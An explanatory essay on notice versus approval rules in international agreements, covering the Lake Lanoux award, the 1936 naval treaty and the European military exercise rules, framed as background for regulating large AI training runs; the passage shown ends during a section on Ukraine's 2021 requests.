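# Notice or approval: how international agreements handle planned military and strategic activity, and what this means for large AI training runs

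## A right to be told and a right to refuse

States often promise to tell other states what they are about to do. These agreements cover warship construction, large military exercises, missile launches, arms deliveries to countries under embargo, and nuclear plants. Some require only notice, while others also require the state to wait for approval.

A notice-only arrangement requires a party to tell others about a planned activity but lets that party go ahead whatever they answer. If the activity may begin only after another party, or a body common to all the parties, consents, the arrangement is approval-based, and the power to stop the activity by refusing consent is a veto. Some laws already require artificial intelligence developers to report very large training runs (the computations that produce AI models from data), and a draft treaty would require approval before such runs begin.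 Governments have decades of experience with both kinds of arrangement in other fields, and many of their agreements fall between the two.

### The steps between notice and approval

In an invented example, Northland plans an exercise with 20,000 troops near its border with Southland. It sends notice on 1 March and can have the troops in place by 10 March. The table shows when the exercise can begin under five rules.

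| Rule | Southland does not answer | Southland objects on 21 March | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | 10 March | 10 March (already under way) | Northland |
| Notice with a waiting period of 30 days | 31 March | 31 March | Northland |
| The same, with a duty to consult for up to 60 days | 31 March | 20 May | Northland |
| Silence rule of 30 days | 31 March | No date | Southland, if it acts in time |
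| Express approval | No date | No date | Southland |

Under bare notice, Northland decides alone, and Southland's answer or silence has no effect. Northland loses no time, but Southland has only nine days to work out what 20,000 troops are doing near its border. It would have even less time if Northland wrote later, because a bare duty of notice sets no minimum lead time.

A waiting period is the time that must pass between the notice and the start. Northland still makes the decision, and a lack of reply still has no effect, but Northland's troops now sit idle for three weeks. Northland can avoid most of that idle time by sending the notice earlier. A waiting period is therefore a small burden for activities that take months to prepare and a large one for anything a government wants to do at short notice.

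A duty to consult obliges Northland to discuss the plan with Southland in good faith, but not to get its agreement. In the example, Southland can ask for talks during the first 30 days, and the talks can then delay the exercise by at most 60 days. Northland still makes the final decision, but Southland can impose seven weeks of extra delay while losing little itself. Without the 60-day limit, a neighbour could keep raising new questions and so hold something close to a veto.

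A silence rule counts the lack of an objection within a set time as consent (United Nations sanctions committees handle some arms deliveries this way). If Southland says nothing, the exercise begins on the same day as it would under a plain waiting period, so the two are easy to confuse. Under a silence rule, though, an objection from Southland leaves the exercise with no date at all. Southland therefore has a veto, but only if it objects in time. If its foreign ministry mislays the letter and misses the deadline, the exercise goes ahead.

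If express approval is required, the exercise cannot begin until Southland says yes, so Southland can block it by not answering as well as by refusing. If Southland agrees on 14 June, Northland can start the next day, more than three months after its troops were ready. Northland could have written earlier, but Southland has no deadline for answering and loses nothing by delaying, so Northland could not have known how much earlier to write.

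Real agreements combine these devices. The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997) uses most of them in its procedure for dams and other works on shared rivers. A state whose plans may do significant harm to others must notify them and supply its technical data. They have six months to reply, and a state that finds the evaluation especially difficult can claim six more. Work may not begin in that time without their consent. If no reply comes, the planning state may proceed, subject to its general duties to use the river equitably and to avoid significant harm. If the state that failed to reply later claims compensation, the planning state can offset against the claim what it spent after the deadline on work that a timely objection would have prevented. If a reply alleges a breach of the general duties, the two sides must consult,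 and the objecting state can ask for work to be held off for another six months. An objecting state can therefore delay a dam for up to eighteen months, but the notification procedure gives it no power to forbid the dam. Urgent works to protect public health or safety can begin without the wait, but the planning state must still notify and consult the others.

### The Lake Lanoux award

That convention specifies what happens when talks fail. Many agreements, however, contain only a duty to notify, and the notified state may argue that this duty is pointless unless its consent matters. Spain made this argument against France in a dispute over a mountain lake, and the five-member Arbitral Tribunal rejected it in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957).

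Lake Lanoux lies in France, on the southern slopes of the Pyrenees. Its water runs into the river Carol, which flows through France for about 25 kilometres and then crosses into Spain, where farmers depend on it for irrigation. Electricité de France wanted to dam the lake, enlarge it from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and generate electricity by sending the water down the other side of the watershed, to the Atlantic instead of the Mediterranean. A tunnel would replace the diverted water with an equal quantity from another French river, the Ariège, which would enter the Carol above the border.

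An Additional Act of 1866 to the boundary treaty of Bayonne governed the two countries' shared waters. Under its Article 11, a state planning works that might change the course or volume of a shared river had to give prior notice to the authorities across the border, so that people there could lodge claims in time and both sides could safeguard their interests. If the works were close to the frontier, the neighbour's engineers could also visit the site. The article did not mention consent, but Spain asked the arbitrators to declare that France could not carry out the scheme without a prior agreement between the governments.

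The arbitrators found that no user with guaranteed rights would lose water, so the remaining question was whether one state needed the other's consent to act. They reasoned that if prior agreement is required and the two states fail to agree, the state that would normally be free to act loses that freedom because the other objects, however arbitrarily. The Arbitral Tribunal called this a "right of veto" and required clear and convincing evidence for such a serious restriction on sovereignty. States usually prefer a milder rule, a duty to negotiate that leaves them free to act even if the negotiations fail.

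Spain argued that both custom and the 1866 text required France to obtain its agreement. On custom, the arbitrators pointed to a multilateral convention on hydraulic power concluded at Geneva in 1923. Its first draft had made agreement between the states compulsory, but the negotiators rejected this and kept only an obligation to study projects jointly. On the text, Spain argued that Article 11 protected its interests and therefore implied a need for its agreement. The Arbitral Tribunal replied that if France could not build without Spain's agreement, it would have to tell Spain about the plan anyway, so a separate duty of notice would be unnecessary. The tribunal reasoned that the drafters would have mentioned consent as well as notice if they had wanted to require it.

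On its own, this inference is a little hasty, because a treaty that requires consent may still specify what the notice must contain or when a deadline starts to run. The later United Nations convention does both and requires consent during the reply period. But the award does not depend on the inference. Spain bore the burden of proof and could not meet it with a text that mentioned only notice.

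Spain's best remaining argument rested on a 1949 standstill agreement. The two governments had agreed to leave the lake as it was until they jointly decided otherwise, while a commission of engineers from both countries studied the question. The commission met that August, achieved nothing and went dormant. The arbitrators treated the pledge as a provisional measure that could not outlast the commission's work. They held that an indefinite standstill would have made the right to build depend on agreement, a requirement Spain had failed to prove.

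But the Arbitral Tribunal held that "France is entitled to exercise her rights; she cannot ignore Spanish interests." France had to give Spain notice even if it considered the works harmless, because the state that may suffer the effects is the sole judge of its own interests. It also had to consider Spain's interests, including those that no legal right protected, and give them a reasonable place in the final plan. A state that breaks off talks without justification, delays abnormally or systematically refuses to consider the other side's proposals can face sanctions.

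The talks give some idea of what such a duty can achieve. Spain had no veto but still obtained large changes to the plan. France first offered compensation but no water, then the return of part of the water and, in 1954, all of it. In 1955 it added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres a year, and in March 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation and to keep a reserve for dry years. Spain's delegation answered that any diversion from the natural course was unacceptable, and France resumed work in April. The duty of notice cannot explain all of France's concessions, because a 1929 arbitration treaty also bound the two states and France could expect to defend its conduct before arbitrators.

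The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that prepares rules of international law, later took the same position in its 2001 draft articles on transboundary harm. The articles allow a state to go ahead with a hazardous activity if consultations fail. According to the commentary, the states likely to be affected would otherwise have a veto in effect. The acting state must still take their interests into account, and the affected states keep any other legal rights they have.

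All this concerns rivers, and the award settled the meaning of one treaty, but its default rule reaches further because the arbitrators drew a military comparison. Spain had argued that the works would give France the physical power to cut off the water in breach of its promises. The arbitrators replied that, on that reasoning, the boundary treaties would have had to forbid every military installation near the frontier that gave one side an advantage. They added that states had so far not made the possession of dangerous means depend on permission from those they might threaten. So a government that wants a say over its neighbour's exercises or launches should not expect a duty of notice to imply one, and has to negotiate for it and get it in writing.

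The arbitrators' grounds for trusting France carry over less well to military exercises. They relied on the principle that nobody may presume bad faith, and they noted that France could not dry up the Carol without harming its own farmland and inviting reprisals along the whole border. Engineers can also meter water, and a state that takes too much can give it back or pay, but an exercise that turns into an invasion does its damage before any arbitrator can meet. The United Nations watercourse convention also lets states withhold data vital to their defence or security, which would make up most of a military notice, although they must cooperate in good faith to supply as much as they can.

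### Stopping an activity and checking a notice

A state that receives a notice may want to stop the activity, or it may want to know whether the notice is true. Verification, meaning the ways others check that a notice is true and complete, can be strong or weak whether the state has a right to refuse or only a right to be told. People often confuse stopping an activity with checking a notice, and treat a right to be told as a weak form of control and a right to refuse as a strong one.

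After the Lake Lanoux dispute, Spain had a right to inspect the French scheme but no right to refuse it. In July 1958, eight months after Spain lost its claim to a veto, the two countries signed the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* on the lake. It created a joint commission of three French and three Spanish members to supervise the building work and then the return of the water. Spain could name an official at its consulate in Toulouse, with diplomatic-style immunities, who had free access to any of the installations at all times. Measuring devices were installed in pairs so that one could reveal a fault in the other. If the commission found a breach, France had to end it and, where necessary, pay for the damage. Disputes went to arbitration. France had already offered a commission and a Spanish inspector during the 1955 talks, while refusing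 any veto, because inspection did not put the scheme itself at risk.

The commission looked for cheating, but it also proposed a new timetable for returning the water. At first, France returned each week's water during the following week. In 1965 the commission proposed settling the account yearly instead, with the return beginning each May, and the governments adopted the change in 1970. The new timetable was close to the seasonal arrangement Spain had rejected in 1956.

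Military agreements can combine notice and inspection in the same way. European states did this for their exercises, and eventually agreed to inspections that the inspected state has no right to refuse.

The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose that Southland must approve Northland's exercise but may not send observers. Northland describes a drill for 20,000 troops, Southland consents, and 35,000 arrive. The veto did not help Southland because it had only Northland's description to judge by. It would have been better off with inspectors and no veto, provided that they could reach the area in time and Southland could act on what they found. But if Southland believes the notice and simply does not want 20,000 troops near its border, inspectors will only confirm what it already knows. It then needs either a veto or enough influence in the talks to change Northland's mind.

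## Warship building programmes, 1936 to 1939

Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty, formally the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, on 25 March 1936. They agreed to tell one another about every major warship they planned to build, and to wait four months before starting work on it.

Naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 had limited the total size of fleets. The 1930 treaty was due to lapse at the end of 1936. When the naval powers met to replace it, Japan asked for the right to match the British or American navy in total tonnage. Britain and the United States refused, Japan left the conference, and the remaining governments gave up on limiting total fleet size. In his *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, regretted this omission, which he considered unavoidable,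 and the missing signatures of Japan and Italy.

The new treaty instead limited the size and guns of each ship, and within those limits a government could build as many battleships as it could pay for. A capital ship (in practice, a battleship) could displace no more than 35,000 tons, an aircraft carrier 23,000 and a submarine 2,000. These figures were for "standard displacement", the weight of the ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Battleship guns could be no larger than 14 inches in calibre, or 16 inches if any of the Washington signatories had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937.

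### Four months before the keel

Part III of the treaty set out the notice system. In the first four months of each year, each party sent the others its annual programme, which gave the number of ships of each class and the calibre of each ship's largest gun. It then sent more details about each ship, including her standard displacement, length, beam, draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), engine power, speed and guns. The builder could not lay the keel until four months after both notices had reached every other party. The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so the wait was 120 days. It began when the notifying government handed the information to the other states' diplomats in its own capital, so slow delivery from there to their governments could not delay construction.

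Suppose a government announced its programme on 1 March and sent the particulars of one battleship on 1 May. It could lay the keel at the end of August. If it made an important change to the design on 1 August, it had to report the change and wait another 120 days, until the end of November. This stopped a government from announcing a modest ship and swapping the plans the day before work began. The wait restarted only for changes made before the keel was laid. If a government altered a ship already under construction, it had to report the change the following January but could keep building in the meantime. It also had to send a full set of particulars within a month of completing the ship.

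Governments had to give notice of all submarines and nearly all surface fighting ships above 100 tons, while an annual list was enough for slow, lightly armed vessels and for auxiliaries. They also had to report warships that their shipyards built for countries outside the treaty. A party could lay down only ships included in its programme for that year or an earlier one.

The other parties did not have to approve a programme, or even reply to it. A government that disliked a rival's new battleship could protest, or plan more ships of its own for the following year, but it could not forbid a ship within the limits. In the terms used earlier, this was notice with a waiting period.

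Under Article 26, a party could depart from its programme during the year only if a change of circumstances affected its national security. Another party's building did not count as such a change if the ships kept within the treaty's limits. The departing party had to notify the others, give its reasons and consult them. After three months it could go ahead even if they disagreed, unless it had agreed otherwise in the talks. The 120-day wait then no longer applied, but the party still had to send each ship's particulars before laying the keel.

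To exceed the limits on size and guns, governments had to use Article 25, which became known as the escalator clause, because Article 26 gave no right to do so. Article 25 applied when a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits, and it also required notice and three months of consultation. A party at war could suspend its obligations immediately, as long as it promptly told the others.

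### The Commons debate of July 1937

On 20 July 1937 the House of Commons debated a bill to give the treaty effect in British law. Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty and minister responsible for the navy, argued that advance notice would reduce suspicion and surprise, two of the greatest dangers in international affairs. He said that a step taken without warning causes far more alarm than the same step taken after an announcement and calm discussion (Hansard, 1937). He conceded that a government might hold back some of its plans, but replied that "we must assume in this Treaty that nations will behave honourably", because otherwise there was no point in making treaties.

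A. V. Alexander replied for the Labour opposition that the treaty was "mostly paper". He thought Article 26 was so broad that it would not restrain any government determined to do as it liked. He also thought the old limits on totals had saved money, because Britain had spent about £55 million a year on its navy between 1923 and 1934 and was now spending £105 million. His party did not oppose ratification, however, because doing so would have cast doubt on Britain's good faith.

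Alexander was right about numbers, because a party could announce twenty battleships without breaking the treaty. He was less fair about the limits on each ship, from which Article 26 did not exempt a party. Winston Churchill, then a Conservative backbencher, had opposed most earlier naval treaties but preferred this one because it had so many "bolt-holes".

Several speakers doubted that anyone would learn much from the notices. Reginald Fletcher, a Labour member and former naval officer, said that intelligence services already learned the main facts about foreign warships. He did not believe that any country, including Britain, would feel bound to reveal the details its navy could keep secret. But Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal, thought the system would prevent surprises like the sudden appearance of Britain's Dreadnought and Germany's Deutschland, two warships that had unsettled other navies.

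Churchill also welcomed the exchange of information, and recalled the rumours before the First World War that Germany was secretly building extra battleships. Admiral von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy, had given assurances about its building, and they had proved true in every respect. William Gallacher, the Communist member, asked whether those assurances had removed the suspicion or prevented the war. Even a true assurance may not reassure governments that cannot check it.

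The bill required shipbuilders in Britain to give the Admiralty full details before they built or converted a warship, and it let officials enter any yard where such work was in progress. The British government could therefore check that its own notices were accurate, even for ships that private firms were building for foreign customers. The bill did not give Britain the right to enter French or American yards, or give those countries' governments the right to enter British ones.

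Mander regretted this. He said every country would send spies to check whether the others were keeping their promises, so they might as well arrange inspections openly. Admiral Sir Roger Keyes answered that naval attachés (officers serving at embassies abroad) already did this checking. He said he had been an attaché in four countries and had never had difficulty finding out what was going on.

### Japan's refusal

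By the time of the debate, the treaty had already lost its 14-inch gun limit because Japan had not joined. Early in 1937 Britain prepared to ask Japan to accept the limit and to warn that Japan might be the only naval power still opposed, according to a telegram in the U.S. State Department's files. Japan refused in March. The United States then reluctantly chose 16-inch guns, and 16 inches became the limit for everyone. Britain had already committed itself to five battleships with 14-inch guns. The first two were the King George V and the Prince of Wales, according to the naval-history site Navy General Board. Churchill warned the Commons that these ships might be inferior to their foreign contemporaries for 25 years.

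The exchange of information with Japan had also ended, because the older treaties had lapsed and Japan had not joined the new one. According to the press report *Naval Intentions*, Duff Cooper confirmed in June 1937 that Japan had not told Britain what battleships it intended to build. Governments relied on estimates and rumours instead. Another telegram in the U.S. State Department files shows that naval attachés in Tokyo expected at least one battleship of up to 50,000 tons. By February 1938, members of Parliament were asking about ships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938).

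On 5 February 1938 the British, American and French ambassadors delivered notes in Tokyo. Britain asked Japan to reply by 20 February with information about its warship building and an assurance that it would keep to the treaty limits. If Japan did not reply, or replied inadequately, Britain would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had authorised larger ships, and would resume its freedom of action in consultation with the other treaty powers. The New Zealand newspaper Manawatu Standard published this passage in *Text of Notes* (1938). Britain was in effect setting a rule that silence would count as evidence of oversized ships, although Japan had never accepted such a rule.

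Japan declined on 12 February, as Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, told the House two days later (Hansard). The Japanese government wanted limits on total tonnage first. It also saw no logic in concluding that it was building oversized ships merely because it supplied no information, according to the press report *Details Refused*. U.S. State Department files show that its navy had earlier insisted on keeping its construction secret, arguing that publishing its plans would weaken Japan's defence and draw the country into a building competition.

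The Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* judged Japan entirely within its rights, since it had not signed. The magazine expected Britain and the United States to assume the worst and lay down larger ships. Japan would then have to do the same, whether or not it had meant to.

At the end of February the Japanese ambassador in London asked the Foreign Office, on his own initiative, what assurances would be enough. The American chargé d'affaires reported the reply to Washington (Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*). Japan would have to state that it had built no ships outside the limits, was building none and had no present intention of doing so while the treaty lasted. It would also have to supply maximum tonnages and gun calibres and warn of any change. Britain saw no objection to giving Japan similar information in return. Parliament would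 hear that the assurances were satisfactory but would not be given the figures.

These terms largely addressed the Japanese navy's worry about publication, but Japan gave no assurance in return. At the end of May, Britain was still asking for some sign that Japan would stay within 35,000 tons, according to the press report *Britain's Reply*.

Meanwhile the treaty powers had to decide whether they could use the escalator clause, which required a ship that broke the limits. They could not prove that one existed. The French representative told the London talks that his government could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, wrote on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence", which he saw as a serious objection to relying on Article 25. He argued that Japan's refusal to supply information was itself a threat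 to American security (Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*).

The United States nevertheless gave notice on 31 March that it would exceed the battleship limits. According to the press report *Navy Strength*, Britain also invoked the clause, citing Japan's refusal to give assurances and reports of Japanese warship building.

In the consultations that followed, the Americans at first wanted no upper limit on tonnage. The French wanted to keep this first departure from the treaty as small as possible (*The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador*). On 30 June, three months after the American notice, the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Duff Cooper told the Commons that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest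 the three governments could agree on (Hansard). Britain did not intend for the present to build anything above 40,000 tons, and hoped that the other European powers would do the same. Italy, which had stayed out in 1936, joined the new protocol that December (*Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

Consultation produced a common size limit even though none of the three governments had a veto. Any of them could have left the talks after ninety days with no limit on the size of its ships. The Americans might have stopped near 45,000 tons anyway, but they had not offered to.

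They were right to suspect Japan, which had already begun the Yamato, a battleship far larger than either limit allowed. But Japan had broken no promise and sent no false notice, because it had never joined the system. A longer waiting period or a more detailed form would have made no difference, and foreign inspectors would have had no right to enter a Japanese yard. The limit failed because Japan was outside it and the other major navies were unwilling to build smaller ships than Japan might be building.

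### The Soviet exemption and the Bismarck

Only countries that had signed the 1930 treaty could accede to the 1936 treaty. Germany and the Soviet Union therefore joined through separate treaties with Britain, both signed on 17 July 1937, three days before the Commons debate.

Japan's absence from the treaty system also led to an exemption for the Soviet Union, which did not have to report ships that it built and kept in the Far East. Japan had no duty to disclose anything, and the other powers thought it unfair to ask the Soviet Union to reveal the fleet that faced Japan. Alexander accepted this reasoning but found it odd that one country would have one building programme "open to the light of day" and another entirely secret. He feared that Japan would expand its navy in response to the secret programme, and that Britain and the United States would then expand theirs.

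Germany accepted the duty to report, but gave Britain a false displacement for the battleship Bismarck, which put her within the 35,000-ton limit when she was heavier. The notice would have been useless to anyone who believed that figure, whether it came two weeks or two years ahead. In the 1937 debate William Astor, a Conservative, had defended the agreements partly by arguing that no European nation had broken a naval disarmament treaty since 1922. Fletcher's prediction about details that a navy could keep secret proved a better guide.

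A ship's displacement is easy to hide. An attaché on a quay can count guns and estimate the ship's length, but he cannot weigh it. The particulars offered a partial check, because a floating ship displaces its own weight of water, and a naval architect can estimate that weight from the hull's length, beam, draught and shape. A government that understates the weight therefore has to falsify at least one other figure or claim an unusually slender hull. Draught is the obvious figure to falsify, because it is underwater and changes with the load. On a hypothetical 35,000-ton battleship with a draught of eight metres, one more metre would add at least an eighth to the displacement, or more than 4,000 tons. Inspectors with access to the yard and its drawings could have found such a difference, but the powers had left that access out of the treaty. European states accepted on-site inspection of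 one another's military activities only decades later.

The size limit also gave Germany a reason to lie. When a treaty requires only notice, a government can announce a ship of any size without breaking a rule. Because this treaty also set a maximum, honestly reporting a heavier ship would have meant admitting a violation. Removing the limit would not have guaranteed a true figure, since navies have other reasons to hide a design, but it would have given Germany less reason to lie.

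Germany openly abandoned its naval commitments on 27 April 1939, when it denounced the Anglo-German Naval Agreement in a memorandum that the British government later included in *The British War Blue Book*. After war broke out that September, Britain suspended all its obligations under the 1936 treaty and notified the United States, France and Italy.

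## Military exercises in Europe since 1975

In 1975, the states of Europe, the United States and Canada promised to announce their largest military exercises. In 1986, they also agreed to inspections of exercises on their territory, whereas the naval treaty of 1936 had provided for no foreign inspectors.

Armies have to practise, but a division on exercise looks much like one preparing to attack. In 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies held manoeuvres around Czechoslovakia while they got ready to invade it. If states give notice of their exercises, their neighbours can compare the notices with what they see, and they have a reason to ask questions when they see a large force that nobody announced.

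### From Helsinki to Vienna

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was a political settlement between 35 states, which included the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania. Under the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, a government had to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, or as early as it could if it arranged the manoeuvre at shorter notice. The notice gave the purpose, the area, the expected dates, and the type and number of forces. There was no threshold for tanks or other equipment. The Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontiers with other European participants, which left out most of its territory.

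Governments could invite observers if they wished, and each host decided how many could come and on what conditions. The Act had no legal force, and it put notices on "a voluntary basis". In September 1981 the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise called Zapad-81 ("West-81") without giving the number of troops. The United States protested, but the Act gave it no way to find out the number for itself.

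The next text came from a conference that opened in Stockholm in January 1984. According to the short history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the two sides argued for eighteen months over the purpose of the talks, because the Soviet Union wanted declarations and the NATO countries wanted concrete measures. A substantial agreement became possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspections on its soil. The delegates had to finish by 19 September, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the document three days later.

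The Stockholm Document lowered the threshold for giving notice of an exercise to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice period to 42 days. It covered Soviet territory as far as the Ural mountains. Amphibious landings and parachute drops required notice if they involved at least 3,000 troops. Once an exercise reached 17,000 troops (5,000 for landings and drops), the host had to invite up to two observers from every other participating state. The document was "politically binding", so a breach could bring protests and embarrassment, but nobody could take it to court or arbitration.

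A series of Vienna Documents from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki conference, then replaced the Stockholm document. The first, the OSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), built on the Stockholm measures and kept the main troop thresholds. It added a yearly exchange of data on armed forces and a procedure for questioning unusual military activity. Governments lowered the thresholds in 1992. The latest full edition is the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011).

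| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required from | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Days of notice | 21 | 42 | 42 |
| Observers | At the host's choice | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops | Compulsory invitation from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, with further limits for other weapons |
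| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year |
| Legal force | Political, voluntary | Politically binding | Politically binding |

All three texts are notice-only arrangements, and the 42 days work as a waiting period.

### How an inspection runs

Observers see an exercise largely as the host presents it. Under the Stockholm rules, the host briefs them, drives them around and sets their daily programme. It can also stop them using their own equipment, except binoculars, which it may examine first. It must show them the major combat units but can keep them out of restricted sites. Observers attend only exercises that the host has announced, so they are little help when a government announces nothing.

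A state that suspects another of holding an exercise it should have been told about can request an inspection, giving its reasons and the coordinates of the area it wants to inspect. The other state must accept within 24 hours. It may dispute the reasons, but the dispute "will not prevent or delay" the inspection. The inspectors can enter the country within 36 hours of the request.

The reply to an inspection request is due within 24 hours, and the team can enter the country within 36 hours of the request. It must finish within 48 hours of reaching the area. The team has at most four inspectors, who can split into two groups and work on the ground, from the air or both. They bring their own maps, cameras and binoculars, and officers of the host state accompany them throughout. The inspecting state then sends a report to every participating state.

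The host may close off sensitive points, military installations and the insides of vehicles, ships and aircraft, but it may not declare a whole training area restricted to keep inspectors away from an exercise. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Europe Security Pact Approved*, negotiators spent many hours on the inspection flights because the Americans wanted to be sure that a team over the Soviet Union would fly exactly where it asked to go. Under the final text, the host and the inspecting state choose the aircraft together, and the team can leave the approved flight plan to look at something if the detour is safe and avoids restricted areas.

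The United States carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. A Soviet refusal would have been a breach that all the other participants could recognise. Under Helsinki, the Soviet government could turn observers away without committing a breach, because inviting them was voluntary.

### Early announcement as a limit

The Stockholm Document also restricted very large exercises, although no state could veto another's plans. By 15 November each year, every state had to circulate a calendar of its notifiable exercises for the following year. A state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless its calendar listed it. For an exercise of more than 75,000, it also had to tell the other states by 15 November two calendar years before the exercise.

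A government planning an exercise of 80,000 troops for June 1990 had to announce it by 15 November 1988, list it in its calendar by 15 November 1989, and send the full notice 42 days before the start. If it missed the first date, it could not hold the exercise at any time in 1990. A government in a crisis therefore could not suddenly send 80,000 troops into the field and present this as training.

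Press and official summaries described these periods as one year and two years, but the text sets deadlines by calendar year, so the required warning varied. An exercise of 50,000 troops needed less than seven weeks' warning if held in early January and more than thirteen months' if held in late December. For the largest exercises, the warning ranged from about thirteen and a half months to twenty-five and a half.

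Later Vienna Documents also limited how often states could hold large exercises. Under the 2011 edition, a state may hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any three calendar years. It may hold up to six exercises a year of 13,001 to 40,000 troops, but no more than three of these may exceed 25,000. The cap makes a build-up easier to recognise, because a second exercise of the largest size within the three years breaks the rules whatever its stated purpose.

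*Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that no state could now mass forces for any purpose without promptly having to account for it and accept inspection. That was true of a state that followed the rules in good faith, but the rules also left several ways to avoid most of the scrutiny.

### Ways around the rules

The 42-day notice requirement does not apply to an exercise that comes as a surprise to the troops taking part. Commanders need such alerts to test whether their units are ready, which they could not do if the drill were announced six weeks ahead. The Stockholm Document therefore let a government give notice when the troops began to move, and required it to invite observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. The Vienna Documents kept this exemption.

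Inspections fill little of that gap. If a neighbour requests one as soon as a three-day alert begins, its inspectors can enter the country 36 hours later, when the alert is half over, and they still have to travel to the area.

The Stockholm text exempts surprise exercises from the 42 days' notice but does not mention the calendar, so it is less clear whether the exemption also lifts the ban on large exercises not listed there. On a strict reading, a surprise exercise of 50,000 troops could still be forbidden. But the ban covers activities "subject to prior notification", and a government can argue that a surprise exercise is not one of these. Russia acted in line with this second reading on 26 February 2014, when it ordered a snap check of about 150,000 troops in its western and central regions while its forces were taking control of Crimea.

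A government can also avoid giving notice by dividing an exercise into smaller ones. The thresholds apply to a single activity under a single operational command, so three neighbouring drills of 8,000 troops each, with separate names and commanders, need no notice under the 2011 edition, even though they involve 24,000 troops in total. On the Stockholm form, governments were asked to state how an exercise related to other notifiable activities, but they could leave out drills below the threshold.

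No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Russia has the same quota as Malta, although three two-day visits cover very little of Russia west of the Urals. Friendly governments could also use up a state's quota before a suspicious one asked for an inspection. The participants saw this risk in 1986, and a chairman's statement in the OSCE's copy of the Stockholm Document (1986) records that they would not use their alliances to get around the inspection system.

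Governments knew about most of these gaps. A 2012 resolution before the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, described in *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information*, called for lowering the thresholds of 9,000 troops for notice and 13,000 for observers. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* explains that neighbours can already agree on lower thresholds between themselves under a chapter on regional measures added in 1999. Changing the document for everyone requires the agreement of all participating states, so any government can block stricter rules for announcing exercises, even though none can veto a neighbour's exercises. The OSCE presented the 2011 edition as the end of an eleven-year deadlock, and no full edition has followed it.

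### Zapad 2017 and Zapad 2021

Russia and Belarus hold a joint exercise called Zapad roughly every four years. For the September 2017 exercise, they declared 12,700 troops, about 10,200 of them in Belarus. The total was above the 9,000 that required notice but 300 short of the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers from every participating state. Belarus still invited observers from several neighbouring countries, on its own terms.

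Western estimates of Zapad's real size ran from about 40,000 to 100,000 troops. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, spoke beforehand of more than 100,000. The estimates differ so much mainly because other Russian drills took place in the same weeks, and analysts disagreed about which of them belonged to Zapad. Counting only the troops on the declared ranges would give a total close to the official figure, while adding the simultaneous air defence, airborne and naval drills would give one several times as large.

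Neither number is enough to determine whether Russia broke the rules. To prove a violation, another state would have needed evidence that the separate drills had a single operational command, which satellite images cannot provide. But if the drills were one exercise, even the lowest Western estimate would put Zapad 2017 at or near the size that required a forecast two years ahead.

In September 2021 the declared figure for Belarus was 12,800, this time 200 below the observer threshold. Russia's defence ministry told the press that up to 200,000 people were taking part in the whole exercise. Most independent estimates fell between these figures, because many Western analysts thought Russia had exaggerated the larger one for effect. A government may want to report a low figure to its neighbours' inspectors while publicising a high one in their press, and the thresholds made it easy to do both.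 If 200,000 troops had formed one activity within the zone, Russia would have had to send every participating state a forecast and an invitation.

The planners probably chose their numbers with the threshold in mind, though two declarations so close to 13,000 could be a coincidence. Doing so is legal, just as a firm may keep its staff slightly below the size at which a labour law applies. If so, neighbours could learn little from the declared number beyond where the threshold was.

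### Ukraine's requests in 2021 and 2022

The Vienna Document gives states a second way to get information, which does not depend on any troop threshold. If a state is worried about unusual and militarily significant activity by another state's troops outside their normal locations, it can ask that state for an explanation. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the first state is not satisfied with the reply, it can call a meeting between the two, and then a meeting of all the participating states. At these meetings, states can discuss the activity and recommend steps, but they cannot order a state to withdraw its troops.

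This part of the system had some use during the first war over Ukraine. By October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification actions in Ukraine, according to the online encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Ukraine wanted these visits, but armed men at checkpoints turned back unarmed observers who tried to enter Crimea in March 2014. In April, separatists in Sloviansk seized a German-led inspection team and held it for about a week. The people who control a road may not feel bound by a state's promise to allow inspections.

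In spring 2021 Russia moved tens of thousands of troops towards Ukraine, and in April Ukraine used the procedure to ask why. Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. Its defence minister publicly described the movements as a readiness check in response to NATO, and on 22 April he ordered the troops back to their bases. Many did leave, but they left some heavy equipment behind.

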